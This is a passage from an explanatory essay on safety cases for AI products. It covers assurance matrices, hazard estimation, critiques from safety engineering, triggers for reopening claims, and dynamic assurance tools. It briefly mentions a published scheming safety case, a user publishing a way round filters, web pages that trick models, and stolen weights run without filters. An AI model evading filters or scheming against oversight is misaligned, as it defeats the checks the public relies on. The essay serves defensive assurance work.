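|---|---|---|---|
| The company writes claims to fit tests it already has. | The claims repeat the conditions of the tests and have later dates. | Someone who has not seen the tests writes the claims. | A specialist's time, and rows the company cannot fill |
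| The team marks every row complete. | There are no open doubts, and no entry has ever got worse. | An outsider rebuilds a random sample of rows from the original records. | Days of work, and access to confidential records |
| Hazards are missing. | All of them come from one team or one document. | Two teams list hazards separately. | Twice the work |
| The team counts evidence twice. | Several reports share a set of questions, a grader or a log. | Each report gets a number, and the team notes which rows would fail without it. | Little, unless the team then needs a new test |
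| Someone changes a criterion after seeing the result. | The criterion has no date, or the result only just meets it. | An outsider keeps a dated copy, and only people who have not seen the results may change it. | Delays when a criterion contains an honest mistake |

Claims worded to fit existing tests are hard to spot because they are usually true. "Larch 2 cannot break into these ten simulated networks" would have excellent support and no missing evidence, but it does not cover any customer's network. A reader can check for this problem by covering the evidence columns and asking whether the claims, if true, would justify the release.

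A matrix with no gaps should raise suspicion. If it has 40 rows, and each independently has a 90% chance of being complete, the chance that all 40 are complete is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. Rebuilding a few rows is a fairly good check. If eight of the 40 are faulty, a random sample of five has a 69% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of ten has a 92% chance.

Comparing two teams' lists of hazards also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose one team lists 30 hazards for the pharmacy chatbot, another lists 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are 24/0.6 = 40 in total. The two lists together contain 36, so about four are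 missing. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will have thought of the obvious hazards and missed the obscure ones. For example, teams tend to leave out the claim that the test environment is isolated, because it concerns the test rather than the product. In several incidents in 2026, test environments that were supposed to be isolated were not.

A rule against late changes to criteria needs an exception for honest mistakes. The researchers in the biology trial lowered a pass mark before they knew who had used AI, so they could not have done it to favour either result.

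None of these countermeasures deals directly with a team that is sure its product is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, regard complacency and confirmation bias as the primary hazards in assurance. They recommend recording defeaters, or doubts about the safety case, and keeping them in the case after they are answered, so that later reviewers can see whether their own doubts have already been raised. They also recommend counter-cases, which take a lot of work but force at least one person to assume that the product is unsafe.

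### What safety engineers criticise

Bloomfield and Rushby worry that AI assurance may address the wrong risks, use inadequate methods and communicate its claims badly. On the first worry, they cite aviation, where they write that accidents have happened because the safety requirements failed to deal with a hazard, and none because engineers failed to verify that a modern aircraft met its requirements. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers had not dealt with the possibility that a fault in a single sensor could make the software push the nose down. A matrix built from their requirements could have had a passed test in every row.

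This suggests that reviewers should spend more time on the claims column than they will probably want to. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because nobody can yet verify a neural network the way engineers verify aircraft software. An AI system can therefore easily fail at either stage.

Bloomfield and Rushby also think that AI developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. The system includes the people who use the model in unexpected ways and the servers that distribute its updates. How widely people use the model also matters. If one answer in 100,000 does some minor harm, a chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day does that harm 1,000 times a day. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object that attention is moving from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when it should move the other way. On this view, the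 pharmacy's row on handovers to a pharmacist would be at least as important as any test of the model.

They would also consider how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether the company could reverse it. The matrix has no column for these, though criticality could include them. For example, offering the chatbot in Spanish is easier to reverse than publishing the weights of Larch 2.

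*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), presented at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, criticises work on safety cases for advanced AI more directly. It argues that this work has taken the term "safety case" from safety engineering but left out much of the practice.

Feakins and colleagues say that safety cases for AI differ from those in other industries mainly in timing. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Safety cases for AI are mostly about whether tests of a finished model reveal anything dangerous. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". By this standard, row M2 for Larch 2, about nerve agents, has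 too little evidence, because it includes only an attack by outside testers. It should also include evidence from before training, such as whether the developers removed texts on chemical weapons from the data, and from monitoring after the release.

Feakins and colleagues also challenge the reason advocates give for using safety cases in AI, which is that safety-critical industries use them. If AI developers leave out those industries' techniques, the industries' success is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI. That reason was not very strong to begin with, because a group of York researchers that also included Habli called the evidence for safety cases weak.

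Some of their other points are less convincing. They object to "risk cases", which an influential paper on AI proposes to review alongside safety cases, partly because the UK's Ministry of Defence rejected them. But according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the government accepted 80 of the Nimrod inquiry's 84 recommendations, and one of the four it rejected was to rename safety cases "risk cases". Rejecting a new name is not evidence against having someone argue the opposite side. Their example, a diagram about weapons of mass destruction and models that hide their aims, has placeholders such as "X%" in place of many of the results. It helps in deciding which rows a matrix needs, but it doesn't show that anyone could fill them.

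AI developers can reply that a field learns from early, imperfect cases. Feakins and colleagues themselves call the existing work valuable and its test methods rigorous. Later authors can, for example, avoid the gaps that reviewers found in Google DeepMind's scheming case. This is a good defence of a research paper but a poor defence of a product release that relies on it, because the public then suffers the consequences of mistakes, as the Nimrod's crew did. The field also learns only from what people publish. Habli and colleagues found very few reports of engineers reusing successful patterns of argument, mainly because few people publish their experiences.

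### When to reopen a row

In safety engineering, a case that nobody updates is known as "shelf-ware". The expiry triggers are there to prevent this. For the five rows on Larch 2, they might work like this:

| Event | Rows to reopen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases version 2.1. | M1 (hacking) and M2 (nerve agents) | The tests were on version 2.0. |
| The model can now browse the web and run programs. | M1 and M2 | It may be able to do things it could not do before, and web pages may contain text that tricks it. |
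| The company switches off a filter for business customers. | M2 and M4 (review of flagged accounts) | The filter also flagged accounts for the staff to review. |
| A user publishes a way round the filters. | M2 and M5 (the promise to switch features off) | The claim in M2 may be false, and the 48 hours in M5 start once the company confirms the report. |
| Hired intruders manage to copy the model. | M3 (security) and M2 | A thief can run the model without its filters. |

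When a team reopens a row, the claim may still be true. The team keeps the old evidence, marks it as out of date and decides whether the change could have affected the result. It also needs a rule for what happens to the product in the meantime. For a highly critical row, the safest rule is to keep the previous version in use until the new one has passed. This doesn't help when an incident triggered the reopening, because the previous version may have the same weakness.

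Repeating every test after every change would take too much work. If the company updates Larch 2 every two weeks and repeats the 300 hours of attacks each time, it needs 7,800 hours a year, the working time of four or five people. It could test minor updates for 30 hours and major ones for 300. But testers should then compare each version with the last fully tested one, because small changes add up. If every update lets another 1% of dangerous requests through, and testers dismiss each increase as noise, the filters will let through an extra 26% after a year.

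A trigger based on monitoring needs a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more real problems but raises more false alarms. Suppose the pharmacy claims that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, and a pharmacist grades 2,000 random answers a month. If the rate is exactly one in 1,000, she will find two unsafe answers a month on average. If three unsafe answers reopen the row, it will reopen in about 32% of months even though the rate has not risen above the limit. A threshold of six would reduce these false alarms to 2% of months, but it would miss a chatbot with twice the permitted rate in 79% of months. For a claim about overdoses, the lower threshold is probably better despite its frequent false alarms.

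### Dynamic safety cases

Engineers traditionally wrote a safety case to get a system approved and did not expect to change it often. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes their reasoning that an argument was invalid to begin with if it needed an update once the system was in operation. The paper instead proposes measuring safety during operation and updating the assurance case accordingly, an approach developed at a NASA research centre.

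In December 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted this idea to advanced AI models. They proposed a management system that combines machine-checkable arguments with safety performance indicators, the measurements that UL 4600 requires for self-driving cars. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the software finds the claims that depend on that indicator, and people revise the argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* builds on that proposal and describes a tool that updates the safety case after each round of tests, another that a regulator could use to check that the evidence is authentic, and a registry where outsiders could trace the changes between versions.

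Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a prototype that can also block a release. It stores each claim as a record with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. The evidence field includes a cryptographic hash, a code calculated from the model file. If the model changes, the code no longer matches, so the developer cannot present an old result as evidence for the new version. In one sample policy, the software allows a release only if the system scores above 0.95 for resisting attempts to trick it and above 0.90 for finding the right documents.

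This kind of automation would catch many version errors that reviewers now find by hand. Combining results is harder. In Zhao's example, two models that scored 0.8 and 0.6 for robustness vote on each answer, and the software gives the pair the lower score, 0.6, as a cautious estimate. But if the pair is right only when both models are right, its true score could be as low as 0.4, because the first could fail on 20% of inputs and the second on a different 40%.

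The software also cannot determine whether a score of 0.95 on a test predicts what real attackers will achieve, or whether the list of claims is complete. The triggers cover only events that someone anticipated, so people still have to reread the most critical rows at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months, even if no trigger has gone off.
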